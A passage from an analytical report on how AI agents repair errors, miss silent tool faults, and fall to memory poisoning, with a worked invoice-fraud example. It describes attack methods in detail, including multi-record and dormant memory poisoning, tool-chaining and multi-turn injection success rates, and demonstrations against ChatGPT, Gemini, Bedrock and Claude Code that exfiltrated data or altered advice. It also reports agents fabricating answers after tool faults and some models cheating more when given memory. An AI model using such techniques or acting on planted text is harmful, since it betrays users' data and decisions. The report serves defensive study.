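All this seems hard to reconcile with the length of the tasks agents can now complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Agents could hardly finish tasks this long if every early error spread through the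 rest of the work, so they must often notice and correct their errors.

Task length alone doesn't establish this conclusion, though it is plausible. In the formula for independent errors, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes feasible tasks ten times longer without any repair. Repair also makes longer tasks feasible. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but fixes half of those errors before they matter, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 61%, the same as if it had made half as many errors. Researchers have to examine the steps within each run to tell whether an agent made fewer errors or repaired more of them.

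In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents or worked across several applications. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every one. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%, without outside help. The two per-run columns in this table are the paper's error counts divided by the number of runs.

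| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (web tasks only) | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The newer Claude model left about two-thirds fewer errors unrepaired than the older one. It made roughly half as many errors and repaired a larger share of them, so both explanations for longer tasks are partly right. GPT-5's lower repair rate can't be fairly compared with theirs, because GPT-5 worked on different tasks through different software, and its records had no screenshots that might have shown a repair.

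Repairs usually came quickly, after a median of two steps in the desktop and browser tasks and three in the web tasks. In one run, the agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem on the next step, and was back on the airline's site three steps later. Some repairs took far longer, up to 78 steps.

According to Serval's summary, Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that models that take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover. Duan and colleagues' later results show that this isn't true of agents in general, perhaps because an agent gets a response from its environment after each action, while a chatbot may only have the user's next message.

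Agents were also more likely to repair an error if they had already repaired a similar one in the same run (76.0%, against 47.5% when the earlier error was of another kind). This is compatible with self-conditioning, because Sinha and colleagues filled the history with uncorrected errors, whereas these histories contained both an error and its solution, which the agent could reuse. Duan and colleagues note that difficulty may also explain some of the difference between the two rates. Some kinds of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that has fixed one easy error will probably fix the next one of that kind.

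Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, but only 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. The tasks with partial repairs were probably harder to begin with, because a run must have at least two errors to be partly repaired. Still, one remaining error can be enough to fail a task, even if the agent has fixed all the others.

### Errors that leave no trace

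When an agent types into the wrong box, the page fails to change as expected, but misreading an invoice has no such visible result. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared these two situations by making tools fail in the middle of a task. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as file systems and travel agencies. In some runs, a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter, each time with an explicit error message. In others, the tool returned a believable but wrong value. A language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and Kraishan compared its judgements with a person's.

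| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a run without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Time-out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Believable wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents raised a problem in about a quarter of cases where the call had worked, so 58.8% overstates how well they spotted wrong values. In the right-hand column, the result for wrong values is close to that for two runs without a fault, which ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. This doesn't show that missing wrong values was harmless, because the measure covers only what the agent changed. If Dana's assistant reads a false bank balance and repeats it to her, she has the wrong balance even though her accounts remain correct.

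Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee a repair either. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool, but they often had no other way to do the job. *Feedback That Backfires* describes small models that repeat a call that has just failed. In Kraishan's tests, such exact repeats were rare. Three or more in a row occurred in under 2% of runs with a fault, although agents often tried the same tool again with different inputs.

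Models with a reasoning mode detected 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their counterparts without one, although they changed their next action more often. Sinha and colleagues found that thinking models ignored their earlier mistakes when computing a sum, but detecting that a new value is false is a different skill, and careful reasoning from a false value still gives a wrong answer. Kraishan instructed two models to check every result, but this made no measurable difference.

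Other experiments also found that agents have more trouble with errors that aren't flagged. *RITE* (2026) gave shopping agents the same history up to a certain step, then a correct value, an explicit failure or a believable wrong value. Only that result differed, so it must account for the differences in outcome. Agents given wrong values succeeded roughly half as often as those given correct ones, and they consistently handled wrong values worse than explicit failures.

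*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents recovered correctly from tool faults in 19% to 68% of runs, and that 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently stating something it had never found out. These fabrications began when the agent first accepted the faulty data, before it had retried anything or lost sight of its goal. The step that caused a wrong final answer may therefore appear much earlier in the record.

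Even a warning may not prevent a wrong answer if the agent assumes it has to answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), software attached a warning to suspect tool results. Many agents mentioned the warning and expressed less confidence but still gave a number, and 70.1% of answers after a warning were wrong. A short prompt saying that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer reduced that share to 18.2%.

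In daily use, a person may be the one who notices an error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had more than 4,000 automated tests. Someone looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the tests mostly kept passing. This is one system described by one author, and failures that nobody noticed can't be counted. Still, it suggests that Dana shouldn't rely on the assistant's own account of its work. Ordinary software could compare each payment with the total on the invoice and reject any mismatch. The assistant's £1,480 would then produce an error message, which agents are fairly good at responding to.

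## Why checks on single steps miss multistage failures

Comparing a payment with its invoice would catch the £1,480 mistake because the error is visible within one step. In a multistage failure, the cause and the harm lie in different steps, sessions or agents, linked by stored or passed-on text, which makes the failure harder to catch. In the notation used earlier, the agent takes a harmful action $a_n$ because its context $c_n$ contains text from an earlier step, and it would have acted harmlessly if that text had been correct or absent.

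Suppose a check $\ell$ examines one step at a time and returns 1 if the action is reasonable given its context. The hardest failures are those where

$$\ell(c_t,a_t)=1\ \text{ for every step } t,\qquad\text{but}\qquad G(a_1,\dots,a_n)=0$$

Here $G$ is 1 if the run as a whole did what the user wanted. This is consistent because $\ell$ takes each context as given, and the fault was already in the context.

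When an attacker plants false text, every step the agent takes can be reasonable given its context, including the first. For example, an assistant that saves a supplier's false statement has accurately recorded what it read. A failure with no attacker usually includes one step that was wrong given its context, such as misreading a figure, but the later steps can look just as reasonable as they would after an attack.

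Sometimes no step contains even that first mistake. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that harmless requests could cause harm once agents remembered them. After a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agent later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking, because it had remembered the request without the limits on where it applied. The tests mostly used one family of models. On one benchmark, the stronger models in that family cheated more when they had memory.

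### A payment that depends on three records

Suppose the assistant has saved these three records in its long-term memory:

| Saved in | Source | Record | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Dana | Regular suppliers' invoices under £2,000 don't need a second approval | Yes |
| April | A colleague | Companies in a regular supplier's group count as regular suppliers | Yes |
| May | An email | Harrowmere Supplies has joined the Harrow Paper group | No |

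In June, Harrowmere Supplies sends an invoice for £1,840 for goods that nobody ordered. The assistant retrieves all three records, concludes that the invoice doesn't need a second approval, and pays it. Without the March record, it would have asked for that approval. Without the April record, it wouldn't have mattered which group Harrowmere belonged to, and without the May record, Harrowmere would have been an unknown company.

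A check on the May record would find no instruction, no account number and no conflict with anything in memory. A check on the payment would find an amount below the limit and a supplier that counts as regular. The June session looks the same whether a fraudster planted the false statement or the assistant misread a newsletter about a supply contract between the two companies.

The assistant could check each new record together with the old ones, but there are many combinations. In a store of 50 records, the newest one belongs to 1,176 different groups of three. The danger also depends on an invoice that hasn't arrived yet. Requiring well-written records isn't enough either. *The Compliance Trap* (2026), which tested web agents, found that a memory could pass a quality filter and still be harmful for a particular model at a particular point in a task.

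### Records that do harm only together

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with 1,227 test cases on ten models. They compared three kinds of attack: a single openly harmful record, several plausible records that do harm when the agent retrieves them together, and a dormant record that matters only when a certain task comes up. The table shows how often the agent's response matched the attacker's target, averaged over the ten models.

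| Defence | Single record | Several records together | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each record before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Search favours reliable sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all single-record attacks, but more than a fifth of multi-record attacks still succeeded. Favouring reliable sources hardly affected single-record attacks but cut the success of multi-record attacks by two-thirds, probably because a multi-record attack fails if any one of its records is left out.

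Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot and argue that a check at the time of saving must either admit the harmless-looking parts or block useful information. Their results show a weakness rather than an absolute limit, because the checks stopped more than half of the multi-record attacks and the combined defence lowered accuracy on clean tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%. But the clean tasks contained no attack records, so that drop doesn't measure how often the defence would reject genuine records that resemble planted ones. Some planted records also looked less harmless than others. One in the paper's illustration contains the attacker's web address, which a stricter check might have flagged.

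*MemIncept* likewise uses sets of harmless-looking queries that together influence an agent. Combining records can also leak private information that nobody told the agent directly. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), all six memory frameworks had a higher overall disclosure rate when the agent received its entire memory than when it received only retrieved records.

### Delayed and gradual attacks

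Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied how attacks develop over time by examining 2,614 simulated multistep attacks on agents with memory. The colleague explains in an article republished by Stuff that the attacks fell into four classes: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

Evaluations that checked each step separately could miss backdoor and slow-drift attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions. According to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report on a study it says was published in *IEEE Access*, these attacks could look harmless for almost the whole task. For Dana, a backdoor might be a saved note that matters only when a certain supplier sends an invoice. Testing the assistant just after it saved the note would find nothing wrong.

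A series of small changes can get past a check that compares each step only with the one before. Suppose an assistant may pay invoices up to £500 without approval, and software rejects any new limit more than 20% above the current one. Ten successive 20% increases would all pass, but together they would raise the limit to $500\times1.2^{10}\approx$ £3,096. A rule that rejected any limit more than 50% above the original £500 would stop the third increase.

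In some of the simulated attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack developed. An evaluator who stopped watching when the behaviour improved would have missed the outcome.

The researchers constructed these attacks, so the study can't show how common such attacks are. A simulation may also leave out much of what would happen in a working office between the planting and the harm. Dana might clear the assistant's memory, a colleague might spot the odd note, or the right invoice might never arrive.

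### Success rates for longer attacks

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that unfold over several turns, using 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. The table shows the share of cases in which the attacker fully achieved the malicious goal against the three newest models.

| Attack | How it works | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | A malicious user gradually talks the agent into a forbidden task | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
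| Tool chaining | A malicious user divides the task into harmless-looking tool calls | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | Outside text gradually changes what the agent tries to achieve | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | Outside text adds intermediate steps that link the user's task to the attacker's | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning | Saved text later makes a harmful request seem acceptable | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

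Tool chaining worked best on all three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection but carried out nearly three-quarters of the malicious tasks when each was split into separate, ordinary-looking requests. In the first two rows the attacker is the agent's user, so those figures don't measure what an outsider could do to Dana. The developers have since released newer models.

Jiang and colleagues compared a multi-turn version of task injection with a single message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. The multi-turn version succeeded more often on GPT-5.1 (21.5% versus 2.1%) and GPT-4o (79.9% versus 62.5%), but neither succeeded on Claude. The longer attack also had the advantage of adapting to the agent's responses, whereas the single message used a familiar format from AgentDojo. In separate tests on GPT-4o and Qwen 3, however, extra turns raised success more than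 extra rounds of rewriting, which suggests that length itself matters.

Defences built for one-shot attacks can work against some longer ones, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that they are hard to adapt. In their own tests on GPT-5.1, a small classifier that scanned each tool result for malicious instructions cut objective drifting from 73.7% to 7.8% and task injection from 21.5% to 2.8%. This suggests that individual messages in a gradual attack can still look suspicious. But the same classifier reduced memory poisoning only to 38.5%, and an attacker who wrote text to evade it might also do better at objective drifting.

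### Finding the step that caused a failure

If checks miss a failure while it develops, someone may still be able to find its cause afterwards. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this, using logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were working on questions that needed web searches, files or other tools. Given a log, a model had to name the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error.

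Their definition compares the failed run with an imagined repair. $Z(\tau)=1$ means that run $\tau$ failed, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If several mistakes qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

Three experts labelled 184 failures by reading the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent responsible and 14.2% in naming the exact step. These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models could do with the same logs. The experts' uncertainty is likely to last longer, because it comes partly from the question of which agent and step caused a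 failure.

Some work from 2026 looks for causes by changing the context and rerunning the model. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from the search results, 95.7% of the bad responses became clean in single-record attacks, 88.9% in multi-record attacks and 92.2% in dormant attacks. This is strong evidence that those records caused the harm. But Gao and colleagues already knew which records they had planted, while someone investigating Dana's payment would not know which ones to remove. *DriftGuard* (2026) addresses this harder problem. It aims to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour while the agent is in use.

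Removing records one at a time can give the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues measure how two records interact by

$$\Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-\Delta_{ij}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the response when record $i$ is missing and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change when both are missing. In the Harrowmere example, removing any one of the three records stops the wrong payment. If stopping it counts as a change of 1, each pair has $\Omega=1+1-1=1$, and each record appears fully responsible. Now suppose the memory holds two copies of the May record. Removing either copy changes nothing, because the other remains, so $\Omega=0+0-1=-1$ for the pair. An investigator who tested each copy separately would clear them both.

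Another approach, which requires no reruns, is to score each memory by how well tasks turn out after the agent retrieves it. *When to Forget* (2026) simulated a useful memory and a nearly useless one, with true values of 0.90 and 0.05. When the agent always retrieved them together, both scored about 0.49. The scores became clearly different only when the agent retrieved the memories separately in about 30% of episodes, a figure that applies only to this simulation. Dana's sensible rule about small invoices could similarly get a bad score just because the agent kept retrieving it with the false statement about Harrowmere.

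### Three meanings of "cause"

Even a complete log may not be enough to trace a failure to one step. In a different run, for example, the assistant might pay a genuine Harrow Paper invoice into the wrong account.

| Step | What the assistant does | Would correcting this step alone have saved the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the invoice for £1,840 | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Records the due date as 5 June instead of 15 June | No |
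| 3 | Copies the account number from an outdated supplier form | Yes |
| 4 | Finds the new form but dismisses it as a duplicate | Yes |
| 5 | Confirms the payment although the bank displays an unfamiliar payee name | Yes |
| 6 | Tells Dana that it has paid Harrow Paper | No, the money has gone |

The first error, at step 2, had no effect on where the money went. Such errors are common in longer runs, since the agents that Duan and colleagues studied repaired about half of their errors. Step 5 is the last step at which a correction could have saved the payment. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the cause is step 3, the earliest of the three steps whose repair changes the outcome.

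Which step to investigate depends on Dana's goal. Dana could correct step 3 by clearing old forms out of the shared folder, or step 5 by having software block a payment when the payee's name doesn't match. The payment block would also catch wrong account numbers from other sources.

The third meaning also depends on what happens to the rest of the run after a repair. Suppose the assistant had also entered the wrong amount. Correcting only the account or only the amount would still leave a wrong payment, so neither mistake would be decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that later actions change "to ensure correctness", but the assumption also makes an early mistake more likely to be blamed. In actual reruns, one success could be luck, so an investigator would have to compare success rates over many reruns with and without the correction.

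All three meanings are hard to apply to the June payment to Harrowmere. Every action that month was reasonable given the assistant's context, so a log of the June session contains no mistake to correct. An investigator with only that log might blame the payment step because it was the last before the harm. The false statement entered memory in May, and finding it would require a log that connected the two sessions.

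That connection also helps distinguish an attack from an accident. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) judged whole runs and counted a security failure only when the record showed that untrusted text had entered the agent's memory or plan, or had influenced its choice of tools. A wrong answer alone did not count. Two reviewers labelled the unclear cases, and their agreement on a sample was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

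Puppala and colleagues also looked for causes of security failures in the agent's design. They ran eight agent frameworks on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the average failure rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. When they disabled persistent memory in two of the agents, failures from planted documents and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%. An agent's design can therefore contribute to failures even when no single step is at fault.

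Finding and removing the original cause may not repair the damage. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which harmful skills led an agent to create other skills. Removing the original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Similarly, deleting the false statement about Harrowmere might leave behind a record of June's apparently successful payment, which the assistant could use as a reason to pay the next invoice.

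## What has happened in deployed products

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, often on agents that researchers set up for the purpose. Reports of attacks on real products fall into three grades. In a demonstration, a researcher attacks a real product and plays the victim, which shows that the attack is possible. An attempt in the wild is aimed at real users, which shows that somebody thought the attack worth trying but not that it worked. Confirmed harm requires evidence that planted text made a real user lose money or data, or led to a worse decision.

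The ElizaOS transfer is a demonstration even though it moved real money, because the researchers sent their own funds to themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues' successful attacks on the ChatGPT and Claude websites are also demonstrations.

### Demonstrations

Four published demonstrations follow an attack from the moment the text enters to its effect on later behaviour.

| Product | Published | Entry point | What persisted | What it did later | Vendor's response |
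|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app for macOS | September 2024 | A web page or document that the user had ChatGPT read | An instruction in saved memory | Sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server | OpenAI blocked the leak, but web pages could still add memories |
| Gemini Advanced | February 2025 | A document that the user uploaded | False facts about the user | Gave answers based on those facts | Google rated both likelihood and impact as low |
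| Travel chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents | October 2025 | A web page whose link the user gave the chatbot | An instruction in a session summary | Sent booking details to an outside server | Amazon recommended switching on existing protections |
| Claude Code | By April 2026 | A software package in a code repository | Altered memory files and settings | Gave insecure programming advice | Anthropic took user memories out of the system prompt |

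Security researcher Johann Rehberger describes an attack on ChatGPT that combined two weaknesses in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The first was that the app loaded images from outside servers, so text from a single chat could be leaked in an image's address. The second was that a web page could get ChatGPT to save a memory. If that memory contained instructions to leak the conversation this way, ChatGPT followed them in every new chat. The image was invisible, so users saw no sign of the leak.

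OpenAI handled the two weaknesses differently. Rehberger reported the image leak in April 2023, and OpenAI partly fixed it that December, but only in the web version. In May 2024 he reported that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. A month later he submitted a demonstration that combined both weaknesses, and in September OpenAI fixed the leak in the macOS app, but not the memory weakness. In *ZombieAgent*, the security firm Radware also got ChatGPT to save an instruction from a shared file, after which ChatGPT leaked data before answering each question.

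Gemini was harder to attack because it generally didn't use its memory tool while processing untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got round this with hidden text in a document that delayed the memory save until the user replied. Gemini's summary of the document ended with a question, and after a reply such as "yes", Gemini saved the false facts as if the user had asked it to. The facts were deliberately silly, including that he was 102 years old. Gemini displays a notice with a link to the saved entries when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could have deleted them. Rehberger accepts that such attacks may be infrequent but argues that the effect on one person could still be serious.

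*When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack that used compaction in Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock has a model summarise each finished session and loads the summary into later ones as part of the system instructions. The attacker's hidden text on a travel page targeted the summariser rather than the live conversation, so the chatbot answered normally while the user was watching. When the user booked a trip several days later, the chatbot made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

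Unit 42 used Amazon's default templates but left Amazon's optional filter against prompt attacks off. Amazon considers the problem easy to mitigate with this filter. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can stop this particular attack, but it reports no results with them on. Each user also had a separate memory, so the attack could affect only the person who supplied the link.

Keeping agents' memories separate depends on correct access settings. In April 2026 Unit 42 reported that the starter toolkit for another Amazon service, Bedrock AgentCore, automatically created permissions that let any agent read and alter every other agent's memory in the same account. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, Amazon replied that nobody should use these automatic permissions in a working system. The finding is another demonstration of what an attacker could do after gaining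 control of one agent.

Cisco demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that it called MemoryTrap. A user asks Claude Code to set up a downloaded project, Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. During installation, one package runs a script that overwrites the memory files of all the user's projects and changes a global setting so that attacker-chosen text enters the context before every prompt. The script also switches automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it. When the researchers then asked where to keep an API key (a password for a software service), Claude Code recommended putting it in the project's source code and gave no warning.

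Even without an AI agent, a script running with the user's permissions could have done a lot of damage, such as copying the user's passwords. The memory files gave it a lasting influence on the advice the user received in projects unrelated to the one that carried the package. Anthropic's position is that Claude Code fully trusts the user of the machine, including scripts the user runs, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested put the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt. Anthropic nevertheless removed this behavior in version 2.1.50.

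In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written for the security guidance project OWASP, Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, calls this the right fix for the path they found. But Claude Code still loads saved memory at the start of a session, so a false note can still reach the model, though with less authority than before.

### Attempts on real users

The best-documented attempts at context manipulation came from marketing departments. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Microsoft named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. The companies were legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

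The prompts were mostly behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source, or words to that effect. The most aggressive examples added a paragraph of advertising copy. Companies didn't need any expertise to do this, because free tools generate the buttons. The makers of these tools market them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

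This route bypasses the defence that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, which was to save only what the user's own message asks for. The link puts the request to remember in the user's message, although the user never wrote it. The model would need some sign that the text came from a link, and would have to treat the link as an outside source.

Microsoft's figures cover what companies tried and are little evidence of whether it worked. The 50 are distinct prompts, and each could have gone to any number of people. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many later answers changed. It did show, with a fictional website, that a click could add an entry to an assistant's memory. It also reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot.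 Its most alarming example, in which a finance chief commits millions to a supplier because of a planted memory, is hypothetical.

Criminals have also tried to use coding assistants. In May 2026 the security firm Socket reported a campaign called TrapDoor, which involved more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions across three public collections that programmers download code from (The Hacker News, 2026). The packages were designed to steal passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. According to the OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, the campaign also used prompt injection against Claude and the coding assistant Cursor. Injected text can outlast a session if it reaches an instruction file, because assistants such as Claude Code load those files every session.

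According to the OECD entry, whose summary is marked as AI-generated, the prompt injection enabled the theft. Socket's findings, as The Hacker News reports them, don't establish this. Several of the packages carried a script that searched for credentials and tested whether they worked, and it could have done this on a computer with no AI assistant installed. This report therefore treats TrapDoor as an attempt at context manipulation.

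One case from August 2026 comes closer to confirmed harm. CoinTurk's Turkish report *Yapay zeka yönlendirmesiyle başlayan saldırı, cüzdanları yeniden hedef aldı* says that Numa Lunah, co-founder of a blockchain project, asked Claude for a link to a transcription app and got the address of a fake copy of the site. The download installed a program that steals passwords and wallet keys. Lunah noticed, disconnected the computer and reinstalled the operating system. While restoring files from a backup, Lunah found that somebody had altered a SKILL.md file, a text file of instructions for an AI agent. Lunah had used the file as a personal style guide. On a clean computer, the altered file would contact the attackers' server and download the same malware.

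A text file can't contact anything by itself, so presumably an agent would read the new instructions and run the download. If so, a real person was attacked with the persistence method that Cisco demonstrated. But the report relies on one victim's account and doesn't confirm that any money was stolen. The first infection came from the fake website, and it is unclear whether Claude gave that address because somebody had planted a page for it to find, or simply by mistake. The case counts as an attempt until someone establishes what the altered file did or what Lunah lost.

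### How common is it?

Most of the cases above are researchers' demonstrations, and none is a confirmed case of harm from planted text. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) described memory poisoning as a technique that researchers were warning about. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, one of them through poisoned memory.

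The evidence on theft and sabotage mostly shows what attackers could do. Manipulation for marketing is already happening outside the laboratory, as 31 companies turned up in one company's email data. Illia Polosukhin, co-founder of the blockchain network NEAR Protocol, responded to Lunah's case by warning that campaigns of this kind are increasing, but CoinTurk gives no figures to support this.

### Reasons the record may be too small

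The delay between cause and harm makes cases easy to miss. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a colleague of Karimipour's compares memory to a notebook in which somebody has secretly written that one person's requests are already approved. Nothing goes wrong until that person makes a request. If Dana's assistant paid Harrowmere Supplies in June because of an email received in May, her firm would probably record the payment as ordinary invoice fraud or a clerical error.

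Investigators may also lack the records they need. Amazon offers logs of every prompt and response, which could show where a memory came from. But Bedrock can keep memories for up to 365 days, so if a firm deleted its logs after 90 days, a memory could remain for nine months after the only record of its origin was gone. Habler, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, says that when untrusted text is mixed with trusted text, the influence of the untrusted text is very hard to trace.

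There may also be no malware for security software to find, because a poisoned memory can be a single plausible sentence rather than a hostile program. Reinstalling the operating system removed the malware from Lunah's computer, but the backup still held the altered file.

Harm from bad advice is even harder to count than stolen money. Suppose Dana once clicked a summary button on an accounting company's website, which added an entry to her assistant's memory, and the assistant now recommends that company's software. She might buy it and be fairly happy with it. To find out whether the entry had left her worse off, she would have to remove it and ask again, which few people would think to do. Accidental contamination is presumably almost entirely missing from the record, because the people compiling it are looking for attackers.

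### Reasons the record may exaggerate

Much of the evidence comes from security vendors. In August 2026, Forcepoint described a travel assistant that read hidden text on a web page and later recommended a fake booking service. The assistant was an example, not a named commercial product, so this is weaker evidence than the four demonstrations above. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* covered the threat as "a huge security risk". Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes the threat on a page that opens with an invitation to see how Forcepoint secures AI agents. Unit 42's report also promotes several Palo Alto Networks products.

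A demonstration can be true even when the vendor publishing it has a commercial motive. The motive is more likely to affect which findings the vendor publishes and how frightening it makes them sound. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their products after receiving these reports, which supports the findings better than anything a vendor says about its own research.

All four main demonstrations depended on an action by the user, who had to ask ChatGPT to read a hostile page, answer Gemini's question, give the travel chatbot a link or approve an installation in Claude Code. This reduces the number of victims, but perhaps not by much, since people use these products to read documents and install packages. The switched-off filter in the Amazon test is a better reason for doubt, because a careful developer would have turned it on.

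People also exaggerate cases when they retell them. Aviatrix, another security vendor, presents MemoryTrap as a real attack in which somebody stole sensitive data, but Cisco was describing its own test. Habler warns in an interview that one poisoned memory could spread to other users and subagents, but the published test covered only one user's machine. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says "over 50 companies" were involved, but Microsoft reported 50 prompts from 31 companies. By contrast, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* mentions the doubts about MINJA's test conditions.

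The companies that run the assistants could provide better evidence, because each can see when a session began from a pre-filled link and whether the assistant saved a memory during it. Counting those memories, and how often later answers drew on them, would reveal far more about the marketing campaigns than counting the prompts in circulation.

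## Separating contexts and tracking where text came from

OpenAI stopped Rehberger's attack on the ChatGPT app by blocking the route that leaked the data, and Anthropic weakened Cisco's attack by taking saved memories out of Claude Code's system prompt. Neither fix required the model to recognise hostile text, as many other defences do. Those defences are popular because a developer can put a detector in front of an existing agent without rebuilding it.

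### Recognising bad text

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench, their memory-poisoning benchmark, then retrained or adapted three of them using examples of memory poisoning.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Attacks caught after retraining | False alarms after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 61.60% | 2.67% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 61.00% | 8.67% |
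| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 47.67% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | n/a | n/a |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as a guard, had the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. But suppose Dana's assistant reads 1,000 emails a month, five of them hostile. PromptArmor would catch three or four of the five and also flag about ten harmless emails, so most of its alarms would be false.

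It caught 84.44% of attacks with a visible sign in the text, such as a command to remember something or a claim repeated several times. It caught only 42.50% of attacks without such a sign, which were false facts, invented records of past successes and hostile steps in new skills.

After retraining, CommandSans raised far fewer false alarms, and PIGuard's detection of the less visible attacks rose from 18.34% to 46.66%. But no retrained detector caught even two-thirds of the attacks, and PIGuard became slightly worse at catching the obvious ones. Dash and colleagues conclude from these results that the weakness is structural, which slightly understates how much retraining helped.

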